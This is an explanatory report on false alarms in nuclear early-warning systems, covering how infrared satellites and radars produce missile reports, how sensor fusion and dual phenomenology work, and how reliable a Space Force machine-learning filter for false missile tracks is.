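# False alarms in AI-assisted nuclear early warning and the classification of ambiguous atmospheric events

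## What nuclear early warning does and what counts as a false alarm

Nuclear early warning is the detection of a missile attack or a nuclear explosion soon enough for a government to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such systems during the Cold War, with radars facing the likely directions of attack and, from the 1970s, satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. The sensors send data to computers, which pass it to command posts, where officers advise the country's leaders. In American usage, early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and control nuclear forces. The sensors run day and night, and no nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so every indication of one has had another cause, such as glare from the sun, a training launch, a falling rocket body or a faulty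 computer chip.

### Three kinds of system

Missile warning means detecting missile launches and judging within minutes what they threaten. A directive of Space Operations Command (2022), a branch of the US Space Force, assigns part of this job to a squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, whose crews use infrared satellite data to detect ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. Ground radars then track the missiles in flight. The results go to the president, the secretary of defense, senior commanders and the Canadian government, among others. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* reports that crews share alerts within minutes, if not seconds, and that they had many to share on 13 April 2024, when Iran launched some 300 missiles and drones at Israel.

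Detonation detection, called NUDET detection in US documents, monitors for the nuclear explosion itself. Most of the American sensors are on GPS satellites. Their reports go to the users of strategic missile warning and to the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which monitors foreign nuclear tests. A detonation report comes too late to warn people at the site of the explosion, but it can confirm that nuclear weapons have exploded and where. Because more detonations may follow, reports must arrive quickly enough to keep up with an attack in progress.

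Test-ban monitoring has a different purpose from early warning, is much slower, and does not lead states to put bombers on alert. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions, and an organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network to detect violations. Its stations record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, infrasound (sound below about 20 hertz, too low to hear) and radioactive particles and gases in the air. Member states receive the findings over hours to weeks, partly because radioactive material has to drift to a station before anyone can sample it.

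People often confuse the three, which leads to bad arguments. For example, analysts may be able to tell a chemical explosion from a nuclear one after three days with the data, but that is not evidence that a satellite crew can do it in three minutes.

### Why minutes matter

In June 1980 a computer fault twice made American command-post displays show missiles that did not exist, and two US senators investigated. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how a real attack would unfold. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, and a submarine-launched missile takes less. Satellites should detect both shortly after launch. Coastal radars should detect the submarine missiles within minutes, and northern radars should detect the intercontinental ones several minutes later. The submarine missiles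 could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole system might work for only a short time.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. US land-based missiles reportedly need up to five minutes to launch after a presidential order. If they take the full five, a 30-minute warning leaves 25 minutes for the first detection, radar confirmation, the officers' conference calls and the president's deliberation. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast may leave no time for these steps.

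The need for speed depends on what a government intends to do with a warning. Under launch on warning, it retaliates while the attacker's missiles are still in the air, so that its own silo-based missiles escape destruction. It can instead wait until the first warheads have exploded, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations, but other writers use it for a launch before any warhead lands, so it is safer to check which meaning a text intends.

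American policy on this point is unclear. A 1981 presidential directive told the armed forces not to rely on an irrevocable launch in response to news of an attack, and a US official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating. Hays writes that current plans contain elements of all three options and that Washington deliberately keeps adversaries guessing. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards launch on warning.

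The difference matters greatly for false alarms. Under launch on warning, a false alarm that gets through every check could start a nuclear war on its own. If leaders wait for detonations, they learn that a missile warning was false when the half hour passes without an explosion. Safety then depends on detonation detection not mistaking something else for a bomb. A false missile warning can still be dangerous under this policy. The same 1981 directive required the forces to be ready to launch bombers on warning, since bombers can turn back, but an adversary who sees them taking off may conclude that an attack is under way.

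### Detection, discrimination and notification

An unusually detailed official account of how the United States sorts its signals is Strategic Instruction 534-16, "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations". US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, issued the 111-page document on 26 September 2011 and released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, on 5 November 2018. The institute's director published a close reading of it in July 2026: Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. (Peter Hayes of Nautilus and Peter L. Hays, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists study, are different people.)

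Strategic Command divides warning into three roles. One of them, detection, means identifying a "mission event", such as a missile launch or a nuclear detonation, against a background of noise and known satellites. The noise includes aurora, solar glare and interference. If noise or a satellite looks enough like a missile, the sensor system or its operator may send a notification.

The next step is discrimination, which in the instruction means sorting mission events that threaten the United States or its interests from those that do not, using features such as location and direction of flight. In missile defence the term usually means telling warheads from decoys, and in test-ban monitoring it means telling explosions from earthquakes. Under the instruction, a missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces,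 allies or national security interests. Discrimination can therefore fail even when detection works correctly. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included four missile launches. The missiles were real, but one produced an unusual projection of the area at risk, and senior officers had to convene to assess the threat.

Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer link or voice, with the who, what, when and where that a commander needs. This step can fail on its own. In June 1980, a faulty circuit in the equipment that assembled messages for transmission generated warnings of missiles that the sensors had not detected.

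According to the instruction, each role has a relationship with its rate of anomalous reports. Strategic Command can adjust that relationship, "but the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Taken literally, this conflicts with the document's repeated demand that warning be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks that basing procedures and decisions on supposedly unambiguous information is likely to be misleading, "if not delusional". A more charitable reading is that anomalies enter at the sensor and later checks should remove them before anything reaches a leader. On that reading, "unambiguous" is a goal for the whole chain, and evidence is needed to show how often the chain meets it.

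### Why a more sensitive system raises more false alarms

A false alarm is a report of a launch, attack or detonation that did not occur. A missed event is a real launch or detonation that the system fails to report. The two are linked because both depend on how strong a signal people choose to require before the system reports an event. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes alerts that start automatically when the data pass preset thresholds, such as those for heat or a ballistic path.

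An early-warning system needs a threshold for how closely a hot spot seen by satellite must resemble a missile before the system reports it. Large rockets are easy to tell from ordinary glints of sunlight, but a small missile under cloud can look like a reflection that happens to brighten and move in the right way. With a lower threshold, the system catches weaker missiles but also reports more sunlight. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but increases the risk that a real launch goes unreported. As long as some missiles and reflections look alike, no threshold can eliminate both errors. A second satellite, a radar that relies on different physics, or a longer look can help tell them apart, though a longer look leaves fewer minutes to respond. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missing launches and overburdening the system "a continuing problem".

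Strategic Command balances speed against the risk of false reports differently for different users. For strategic warning, which covers attacks on North America, the instruction leaves "little room for error". For theatre warning, which protects troops and allies in a region from shorter-range missiles, commanders have adopted "assured" warning, which means the fastest possible report, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". That trade-off is sensible for soldiers, who lose ten minutes in a shelter if a report is false and may die if a real attack goes unreported, but a president considering retaliation faces different risks.

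Theatre and strategic warning use the same infrared satellites and the same control station, which sends the data for each through separate channels. Hayes worries that a fault in the shared part of the system could affect both, and that an error in a regional conflict could now spread quickly into a centralised global system. He infers this from the architecture and gives no case in which it happened.

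### Three levels of false alarm

Published counts of false alarms differ by factors of thousands, mainly because people count at different points in the chain.

The lowest level is the false track on a console. A track is a series of detections that software has joined into the path of one supposed object. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article for the Space Force's procurement arm, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These false alarms are tracks that an operator reviews and discards, or that software might discard for him, not warnings of attack. Together the figures imply about five real events a month, whereas Hayes cites six to twenty missiles in a single uneventful shift at Buckley. The two sources almost certainly use different definitions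 of a real event.

A false report to commands is more serious because it has passed from the people who handle the sensor data to others who may act on it. In June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed an attack, and bomber crews started their engines. The president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for take-off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents. Commanders suspended the alert because the warning sensors themselves showed nothing unusual.

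Strategic Command's definition of a "false report" in theatre warning covers any released report of an event that did not occur. It also covers any released report that fails the criteria for release, so a report of a real missile can count as false. Strategic Command has separate categories for two reports of one missile under different track numbers ("double release") and for some errors about missile type ("mistyping"), although either could mislead the recipient. It calls a missed launch a "mission failure".

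The top level is the false attack warning to leaders, in which the president or officials responsible for advising him hear that an attack may be under way. The usual example is 9 November 1979, when software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The National Security Archive links that incident to a series of alarming telephone calls in the middle of the night, which Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, later recounted. The boundary with the level below is not sharp, since the alerts of both 1979 and 1980 also brought senior officers into a conference.

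The number of false alarms in Hart and Goldwater depends heavily on which level of conference is counted. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, American duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor data and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences, the next stage, and never convened a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president. The 3,703 figure overstates the danger because it includes calls prompted by a change in a sensor's position. The four threat assessment conferences include the one for the Kuril exercise, so not all of them were responses to phantom launches.

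### What is public

No comparable count for recent years is public. Strategic Command also withheld the ten measures it uses to grade theatre warning, so Hayes could only suggest what they concern. It also withheld the details of how reporting would continue if both main processing sites failed. Hays notes that the rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified, and Saltini and colleagues say they inferred the function of some subsystems from open sources. Some of the withheld information can be found elsewhere. For example, the censors removed a relay station's location from the instruction, but outside researchers have found the station on Guam using satellite photographs.

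A further limit is that the instruction dates from 2011, and Hayes warns that a later version may have replaced it. The hardware has also changed since then. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*, one warning squadron has begun to use FORGE, a new ground system that will handle data from the existing infrared satellites and their successors. The instruction is therefore good evidence of how Strategic Command defined its task and its errors in 2011, but weaker evidence of what crews see on their screens now.

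## How infrared satellites and radars produce a missile report

A missile report normally begins with a satellite, because a satellite can detect a launch before the missile rises above any radar's horizon. The main American warning satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, where each one matches the Earth's rotation and stays over the same longitude. Their telescopes record infrared light, which a large rocket gives off in large amounts for the few minutes its engines burn. In that time the crew and its software must work out whether the heat comes from a missile, what type it is and roughly where it is going.

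### From a hot spot to a track

The current satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), and each one over the equator has two infrared sensors. According to the U.S. Space Force, one scans the Earth continuously for strategic warning, while the other, a "step-starer", points at selected areas and returns to them quickly. Satellites over the equator have a poor view of the far north, so other sensors are carried on host satellites in elongated orbits. Their main job, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*, is to detect missiles launched from submarines in the North Pole region.

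A missile's plume first appears as one bright patch among many, a lot of them sunlit cloud. Designers reduce the problem by choosing which wavelengths the sensor records. Lockheed Martin's *SBIRS Fact Sheet* (2017), the manufacturer's own description, lists short-wave, mid-wave and "see-to-ground" bands. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb certain short-wave and mid-wave light, so a sensor tuned to those wavelengths receives little sunlight from the ground or low cloud. Hot rocket exhaust contains the same two gases and emits light at those wavelengths, which the sensor can detect once the missile has climbed above the thickest air. A see-to-ground band records wavelengths that pass through the air, so it can detect a missile sooner after ignition but also picks up more of the background. Neither choice removes sunlight reflected by high cloud, which lies above most of the water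 vapour.

Software then flags any pixel that is much brighter than its usual background. The real thresholds are not public, but invented numbers can show how the threshold affects the number of flags caused by noise. Suppose one sweep of the Earth gives a million readings, with random noise that follows a bell curve. If the threshold is five standard deviations above the average, noise alone triggers a flag about once every three or four sweeps. At four standard deviations, it triggers about 32 flags per sweep.

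The next sweep removes most of these false detections. Software uses the first detection to calculate the small region, or gate, that a real missile could have reached by then, and ignores anything outside it. If the gate holds 100 pixels, noise crosses the lower threshold inside it about 0.3 per cent of the time. The 32 false detections per sweep then produce about one false pair every ten sweeps, and requiring a third detection cuts the rate to about one every 3,000 sweeps. Designers can therefore lower the threshold to catch dimmer missiles and let the tracking step remove the noise, although confirming a missile then takes more sweeps. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation analysis of Chinese military writing, describes a 2021 proposal by three Chinese experts that works on this principle.

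Real backgrounds are harder to remove than random noise because they persist from one sweep to the next. The infrared sensors of the Defense Support Program (DSP), the predecessor of SBIRS, also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). A fire can burn for hours but stays in one place, whereas a missile climbs and accelerates. An aircraft using its afterburners moves, but more slowly than a missile and without leaving the atmosphere. Early DSP satellites detected many such sources, and according to Hayes this led to a special project, Fast Walker, to use their data on Soviet Backfire bombers. Aurora spreads and changes shape, so it rarely follows the path of a single rising object.

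Solar glare is harder to deal with because a reflection can brighten and appear to move as the angles between the sun, the cloud and the satellite change. The main defence is to view the same place from a second satellite. Sunlight reflected towards one satellite will usually miss another thousands of kilometres away, while a burning rocket shines in all directions.

Two views also show where the object is. One satellite measures only a direction, so a bright spot could be a plume high in the atmosphere or a cloud further along the same line. With two satellites, the lines of sight to a real missile cross at its position. If the lines pass far apart, the two detections are not of the same object. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction treats this stereo coverage as the standard for theatre warning and rates a region "green" only if two satellites can view all of it. The sensitivity standard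 is normally the ability to detect a Scud B, a short-range Soviet missile, or another missile if that one is the dimmest threat.

### From a track to a predicted impact

The next step is to match the track to a type of missile. Brightness, acceleration and the length of each stage's burn differ between designs, so software can compare the track with stored profiles. The type indicates how much longer the engines will burn and therefore how far the missile can go. The crew can also check the track against launches it already knows about. The 2011 instruction sorts American and cooperative launches by whether they could become reportable and how likely the sensors are to detect them. One category covers small research rockets, which the sensors might detect but are not expected to.

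Software can extend the track backwards to estimate a launch point and forwards to estimate a heading. Lockheed Martin claims accurate reporting of launch points, trajectories and impact points, but the impact point is hard to predict precisely while the engines are still burning. A ballistic missile coasts under gravity after its engines stop, so its position and velocity at that moment largely determine where it will land. A missile on the most fuel-efficient path to a target 10,000 km away is travelling at about 7.2 km per second when its engines stop. An error of one metre per second in that speed moves the predicted impact by about 6 km, and an error of 50 metres per second moves it by about 300 km. Early predictions therefore describe an area at risk. The instruction requires theatre messages to give an estimated time to impact and either an impact point or the areas at risk, and to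 update these estimates as better data arrive.

When the engines stop, the plume disappears and radars have to take over. Satellites show the radars where to search, which Aviation Week's *An Exclusive Look At Sbirs And Its Capabilities* describes as cueing. A radar measures distance directly by timing the echoes of its radio pulses, while a single infrared satellite cannot measure distance directly. A few minutes of radar data can therefore narrow the impact area considerably.

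Radars also pick up signals that do not come from missiles. Auroras contain electrically charged air that reflects radio waves, other transmitters cause interference, and thousands of satellites and pieces of debris cross the beam. Operators identify satellites and debris using a catalogue of known objects, to which the warning radars contribute. Software can also project an unknown object's path to see whether it will stay in orbit or hit the ground.

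Hayes reads the instruction as describing the American radar network as it stood in 2011. Early-warning radars at Clear in Alaska and Cape Cod in Massachusetts watched for missile attacks from land and sea. Upgraded radars at Thule in Greenland, Beale in California and Fylingdales in England did the same and also supplied tracks to missile defences. Another radar, PARCS, assessed the character of an attack.

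The results then go to the warning centres by two routes at once, a fast ordinary link and a slower one meant to survive an attack. Sending everything twice makes delivery more likely, but the receiving centre has to delete the second copy of each message, or one detection could look like two.

### The American system in 2026

The United States is replacing nearly every part of this chain. The Space Force moved the last two DSP satellites into a disposal orbit in September 2026, 56 years after the first launch. Sodders's *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary* reported in August that SBIRS, now the primary system, has six satellites over the equator and several sensors in elongated orbits. Its successor over the equator, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), is supposed to detect faster and dimmer missiles. Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile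 warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) attributed the first satellite's delay to a crowded launch schedule. The satellite has been ready since January 2026, but in August Sodders still described it as available for launch.

The larger change is a move to lower orbits. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* quotes congressional auditors on the plan, which calls for at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit. The auditors attributed the move to two concerns, that the present satellites may be unable to warn effectively of some new weapons and that a few satellites in fixed positions make good targets. Lower satellites also receive a stronger signal, since the same heat source appears about 1,300 times brighter from 1,000 km than from 36,000 km. But a low satellite covers only a small area and soon passes out of range, so software has to hand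 each track from one satellite to the next. At each handover, the software may lose a missile or join two unrelated objects into one track.

Little of this is in service. In *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*, Wall (2026) counted 84 satellites of the first operational group in orbit on 10 October 2026, all for relaying data. ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* gives the same total, so none of the group's 28 missile-tracking satellites had been launched by then. The group should begin providing an initial capability in 2027. A separate set of warning satellites in medium orbit is also late. Shortages of parts such as circuit boards helped push its first launch from September 2026 to May 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO Flags Space Force Satellite Supply Chain Risks*.

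The quality of the new satellites is also in doubt. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon was overestimating the readiness of some critical parts. In an internal Space Force report from January 2026, officials saw a "high probability" of finding critical defects only after launch, according to *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, a Bloomberg account carried by The Straits Times. The Space Force report also called the programme revolutionary for missile surveillance and said that the contractors were addressing the problems.

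FORGE is a ground system meant to serve SBIRS, Next-Gen OPIR and the satellites in medium and low orbits. SBIRS sends raw data to Earth, so a software update at a ground station can alone change which signals become reports. The warning squadron at Buckley accepted the hardware for FORGE's data processing in April 2024 and the software on 23 September 2025. The U.S. Space Force says the software is faster and more accurate, but gives no figures and no false-alarm rate.

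A common ground system makes it easier to combine views from different satellites, but it also concentrates risk. This consolidation began before FORGE. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System* describes how three older ground systems were merged into one primary and one backup station. A backup station protects against a fire or a power cut, but not against a fault in software that both stations run.

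### The Russian and Chinese systems

The Soviet Union launched its first Oko ("eye") warning satellite in 1972 and put the system on combat duty in 1982. The satellites followed elongated orbits and viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising plume would stand out against black space instead of the bright Earth. This made sunlit cloud less of a problem, but sunlight on high cloud still caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Russia has been replacing Oko with a system called EKS since 2015, and it also has several generations of large ground radars. In 2001, a fire in a single building, the control centre outside Moscow, cut contact with the Oko satellites but left the radars unharmed.

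China has built large radars and infrared satellites more recently. Richter and Tom cite the Pentagon's assessment, in its 2025 report on Chinese military power, that China uses both to detect intercontinental missiles in time to launch a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes. China therefore has the hardware to check one type of sensor against the other, but it is much less clear whether its procedures require that check.

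### Three ways to combine sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is happening. Engineers can combine the data at three stages. They can combine the raw measurements and then check for a target. They can have each sensor's software extract features, such as speed, heading and brightness over time, and then classify all the features together. Or they can classify each sensor's data separately and combine only the classifications.

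Combining raw measurements from a satellite and a radar can reveal a missile that neither sensor would report alone. Suppose each signal is scored by how many standard deviations it stands above its sensor's noise, and a score of 4 is enough for a report. A faint missile that scores 3 on both sensors goes unreported if the system evaluates each sensor separately. If the system combines the raw measurements, it adds the scores and divides by the square root of two, since independent noise partly cancels. The combined score is 4.2, which is enough for a report.

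Now suppose there is no missile, but a fault gives the satellite a score of 10 while the radar detects nothing and scores 0. The combined score is 7.1, well above the threshold. If each sensor gave a separate verdict, an officer would see that they disagreed and know which one to doubt. A well-designed program that uses raw measurements would also catch this fault by testing whether its inputs agree, but only because its designers kept the sensors separate for that test.

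Combining features falls between the other two methods. It needs less data than combining raw measurements, and it can use patterns that no single sensor would reveal, such as a plume of one missile type followed by a radar track that fits another. An analyst can later find out whether the radar contributed anything if the classifier stores each sensor's features with its answer, but not if it produces only a label and a confidence score. Machine learning makes this harder when even the designers have trouble explaining how much weight the program gave to each input.

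The methods can also be used together. Under the 2011 instruction, the SBIRS ground station combines satellite data into event reports, while infrared and radar coverage are rated separately. Merging data from similar sensors early and from different sensors late increases sensitivity within each type and still leaves two results to compare.

### Dual phenomenology

Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two types of sensor that rely on different physics, normally infrared and radar. Richter and Tom say the United States requires it before launching a retaliatory strike. It works because most background events and objects can cause a false detection in only one type of sensor. Sunlight on a cloud does not produce the radar echo of an object in space, and orbiting debris has no rocket plume for an infrared sensor to detect. Two infrared satellites do not meet the standard, even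 with a good stereo view, because they rely on the same physics and usually the same software.

The check works only if both types of sensor cover the area and detect the object in time, and their reports agree on where it was and when. The people assessing the attack must also know that the two reports came from separate sources.

The 2011 instruction rates a sensor type green if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, yellow if it covers 25 to 75 per cent and red if it covers less. Infrared and radar could both be rated green but overlap on only half of the area if each had gaps where the other had coverage. Radar confirmation also takes time, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. Hayes suggests that the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology is among the performance measures that Strategic Command withheld.

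Even when the infrared and radar sensors both work, a fault in equipment they share can make a false report appear confirmed by both. The circuit that failed in June 1980 was in such equipment, downstream of the sensors. If a faulty computer supplied both displays, it could show them in agreement, and only someone with a separate line to the sensor sites would find out. A single fault that makes supposedly independent sources wrong together is called a common-cause failure, and it also undermines any calculation that treats two confirmations as independent.

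Cueing creates a weaker link of the same kind. A radar that searches where a satellite has reported a missile is more likely to find something there, especially if its operators accept fainter echoes in that region. Its report is still useful but no longer fully independent of the satellite's. Shared locations can also cause errors, though more likely a missed event than a false alarm. Hays points out that many command facilities cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, where one attack, power failure or natural disaster could affect several at once.

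Dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a launch with both infrared satellites and radar, cannot show whether a real rocket is a threat. A test missile or a space launch passes the check because it produces a real plume and radar echo.

Weapons that do not fly ballistic paths are harder for this system to track. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides on an ordinary rocket, so satellites can detect the launch, but it then flies low and can turn, so a prediction based on its path when the engines stop may be far off. Radar confirmation also comes late, because the Earth's curvature hides low-flying objects until they are closer. A warhead 1,000 km up rises above a ground radar's horizon at a distance of about 3,700 km. A glide vehicle at 40 km appears at about 700 km, and at 5 km per second it covers that distance in under two and a half minutes. For a cruise missile 100 metres above flat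 ground or sea, the distance is only about 36 km.

Cruise missiles and bombers are also hard for satellites to detect, since their engines give off far less heat than a large rocket. Many can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, and long-range sensors cannot distinguish between the two. The new American satellites in low orbit should help track gliding weapons. But if infrared satellites supply both the first detection and the tracking, the confirmation will depend on infrared radiation, just as the original report did. Planners could add airborne or over-the-horizon radars, or accept that they will often have only one kind of evidence for these weapons.

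### Whether Chinese fusion research weakens the check

Richter and Tom argue that China probably lacks safeguards based on dual phenomenology, and that its research on fusion and AI could undermine any that exist. They cite studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military that use AI-assisted models to combine data on a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one fused answer. In another study, people associated with the Korla missile test complex try to make recognition faster and more automatic. Officers who receive only the fused answer may be unable to trace it back to a radar or a satellite. Under the pressure of an incoming strike, they might accept a high-confidence result instead of waiting for two systems to agree.

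A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed events. More recently, a director at a Rocket Force research academy received praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. Chinese researchers do study false alarms, including the infrared sources that cause them, but Richter and Tom found mostly technical remedies and few political or procedural proposals. They also found Chinese experts who warned about the danger, including one who cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 in the military's newspaper in 2021 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom consider it unlikely that China would keep an automated retaliation system, and they note that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in 2024.

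Richter and Tom themselves make a good case for fusion. Combining sensors reduces the effect of noise or error in any one sensor, keeps the system working if one fails, and speeds up detection. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to improve the quality of the data and help to tell real attacks from false ones. If they are right, a fused system could raise fewer false alarms than a crude rule that accepts any radar track near any hot spot. The benefit is clearest for ordinary noise, which differs from sensor to sensor, and weakest when the fusion software itself is faulty, which is when a separate infrared or radar assessment would be most valuable.

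The argument about China is more tentative than its opening summary suggests. Richter and Tom accept that data fusion alone does not rule out dual phenomenology, and that outsiders cannot judge China's requirements with high confidence. Engineering papers are also an uncertain guide to command-post procedures. If work on data fusion were enough to cast doubt on dual phenomenology, the United States would look suspect too, since Hays lists better data fusion among the aims of FORGE.

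Richter and Tom also name three signs that would change their view: fused results that only advise officers and are not the basis for nuclear use, separate algorithms that each assess data from one type of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms among China's leaders. They found few such signs in Chinese journals, although any government would probably keep the first two secret.

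## Machine learning that filters false missile tracks

Space Force crews handle at least 6,500 potential missile events each month and have to reject nearly all of them. Sodders reports about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The Space Force expected more tracks as it added satellites and as wars produced more launches, so it funded a program that Northrop Grumman is developing to recognise false tracks before they take up an operator's time.

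The project, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, began as an entry in a 2022 staff competition at Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm. Anita McCorvey, whose office maintains the SBIRS satellites' systems, won with her team and received $3 million towards the project's $5.4 million budget. She said the competition let her avoid the normal budget cycle, which would have taken much longer.

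### How a false-track classifier works

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, here "missile" and "not a missile". Before it runs, tracking software joins several detections into a track, and software then describes the track as a list of numbers, called features. Sodders mentions dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, also mentioned shape when he described the system to C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in January 2024.

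Engineers then train the classifier on old tracks already labeled real or false. The program adjusts the weight of each feature until most missiles score high and most other tracks score low. It can weigh many features together, which is its advantage over hand-written rules. A reflection may move as fast as a missile without climbing like one, and an aircraft may climb without the same acceleration. A separate limit on each feature could let both through, but the combination of features shows that neither is a missile. Northrop Grumman has not published the type of algorithm it uses.

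The classifier scores each new track, and the filter removes those that score below a threshold. In an invented example, engineers test the classifier on 1,000 false tracks and ten missiles, and the lowest-scoring missile gets 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 800 of the false tracks score below 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 removes 80 per cent of the false tracks and keeps all ten missiles. A threshold of 0.3 might remove 950 false tracks but also two of the missiles.

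It is unclear what the Space Force's filter does with a track that scores below the threshold. Sodders says that operators are presented with fewer false events, which implies that the software hides the rest. Stengel said that when a track did not seem like a real missile, the system would still present it to an operator to decide. Hiding the track saves the crew time, but nobody at the console can correct a mistake. If the software only labels the track, the crew can correct mistakes but has just as many tracks to deal with. The two accounts would be consistent if the software hid the lowest-scoring tracks and labeled the doubtful ones, but neither includes that detail.

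The software should hide a track only if the chance that it is a missile is very small. If missing a missile is a million times as bad as one needless review, that chance should be below about one in a million. Engineers cannot confirm a probability that small by testing the software on 100,000 tracks.

### The test behind the 80 per cent claim

The public evidence for the filter is one proof-of-concept study. It used more than 100,000 real and false tracks and, according to Sodders, cut false tracks by 80 per cent without losing any real event. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives the same figure for the SBIRS satellites over the equator. Northrop Grumman's own undated page, *Ground Systems*, calls the filter a "concept" and claims a cut of only 70 per cent. The gap could come from a different test or a more cautious threshold, but nobody has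 explained it publicly.

With 1,200 false tracks for each real event, an 80 per cent cut leaves 240 and a 70 per cent cut leaves 360. At 6,500 potential events a month, one occurs about every seven minutes. An 80 per cent cut would lengthen that interval to about 33 minutes. The crew's work would probably fall by less than 80 per cent, because the tracks that a classifier rejects most confidently are likely to be the ones that people also reject quickly. The remaining tracks would look more like missiles and take longer to check.

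The more important half of the claim is that the filter discarded no real events. How strong that evidence is depends on the number of real events in the test, which Sodders does not give. If the test had the same 1,200-to-1 mix as the crews' workload, only about 83 of the 100,000 tracks would be real. A filter that wrongly discards one missile in 28 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of keeping all 83. A perfect result on 1,000 real tracks would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any error rate above about one in 330, and on 10,000 any rate above about one in 3,300. These limits assume that future missiles resemble those in the test.

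The test result also depends on when the engineers chose the threshold. If they chose it after seeing the scores, they could have placed it just below the lowest-scoring missile, and even a poor filter would then have lost no missiles. A convincing test would fix the threshold using one set of tracks and count the errors on another, ideally from a later period. The published accounts do not show whether Northrop Grumman did this.

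### What counts as a real event

Sodders's figures imply five real events a month, far below every other official count of missiles. A 2016 report in Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an Air Force division chief's figures for a typical year. C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021) gives a total for 2020 from the commander of a warning squadron at Buckley. *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (2026), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, gives a count from the center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, for its outgoing commander's two years in charge.

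| Source | Period | Missiles or missile events | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodders | 2023 | Implied by the 1,200-to-1 ratio | About 5 |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | A typical year, as of 2016 | Over 300 | About 25 |
| C4ISRNET | 2020 | About 1,000 | About 83 |
| DVIDS | About two years to May 2026 | Over 7,700 | About 320 |
| Hayes | One uneventful shift | 6 to 20 | 360 to 1,200, if there are two shifts a day |

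Some of the growth is real, since the Missile Warning Center's work increased by 76 per cent during a period that included the war in Ukraine and Iran's attacks on Israel. The low end of Hayes's range is close to the centre's count. But Sodders wrote in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, so five a month cannot be the number of missiles the satellites detected.

One possible explanation is that Sodders uses "real event" for something narrower, such as a launch that crews had to report as a threat. Another is that the 1,200 includes every track the software forms, while the 6,500 includes only those that people examine. In that case, at the 2020 rate of 83 missiles a month, crews would examine about 77 false tracks for each missile, and an 80 per cent cut would leave about 15. The software would form about 100,000 tracks a month, which is close to the size of the proof-of-concept study, though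 this may be a coincidence.

The number also depends on how people classify real heat sources that are not missiles. The Air Force official counted over 10,000 "events of interest" a year separately from missile events. In July 2025, a senior general credited the warning crews with tracking thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years, according to the U.S. Space Force. Those infrared events may include fires, explosions and aircraft. Counting events such as oil well fires as false alarms gives a much higher ratio than counting them as correct detections.

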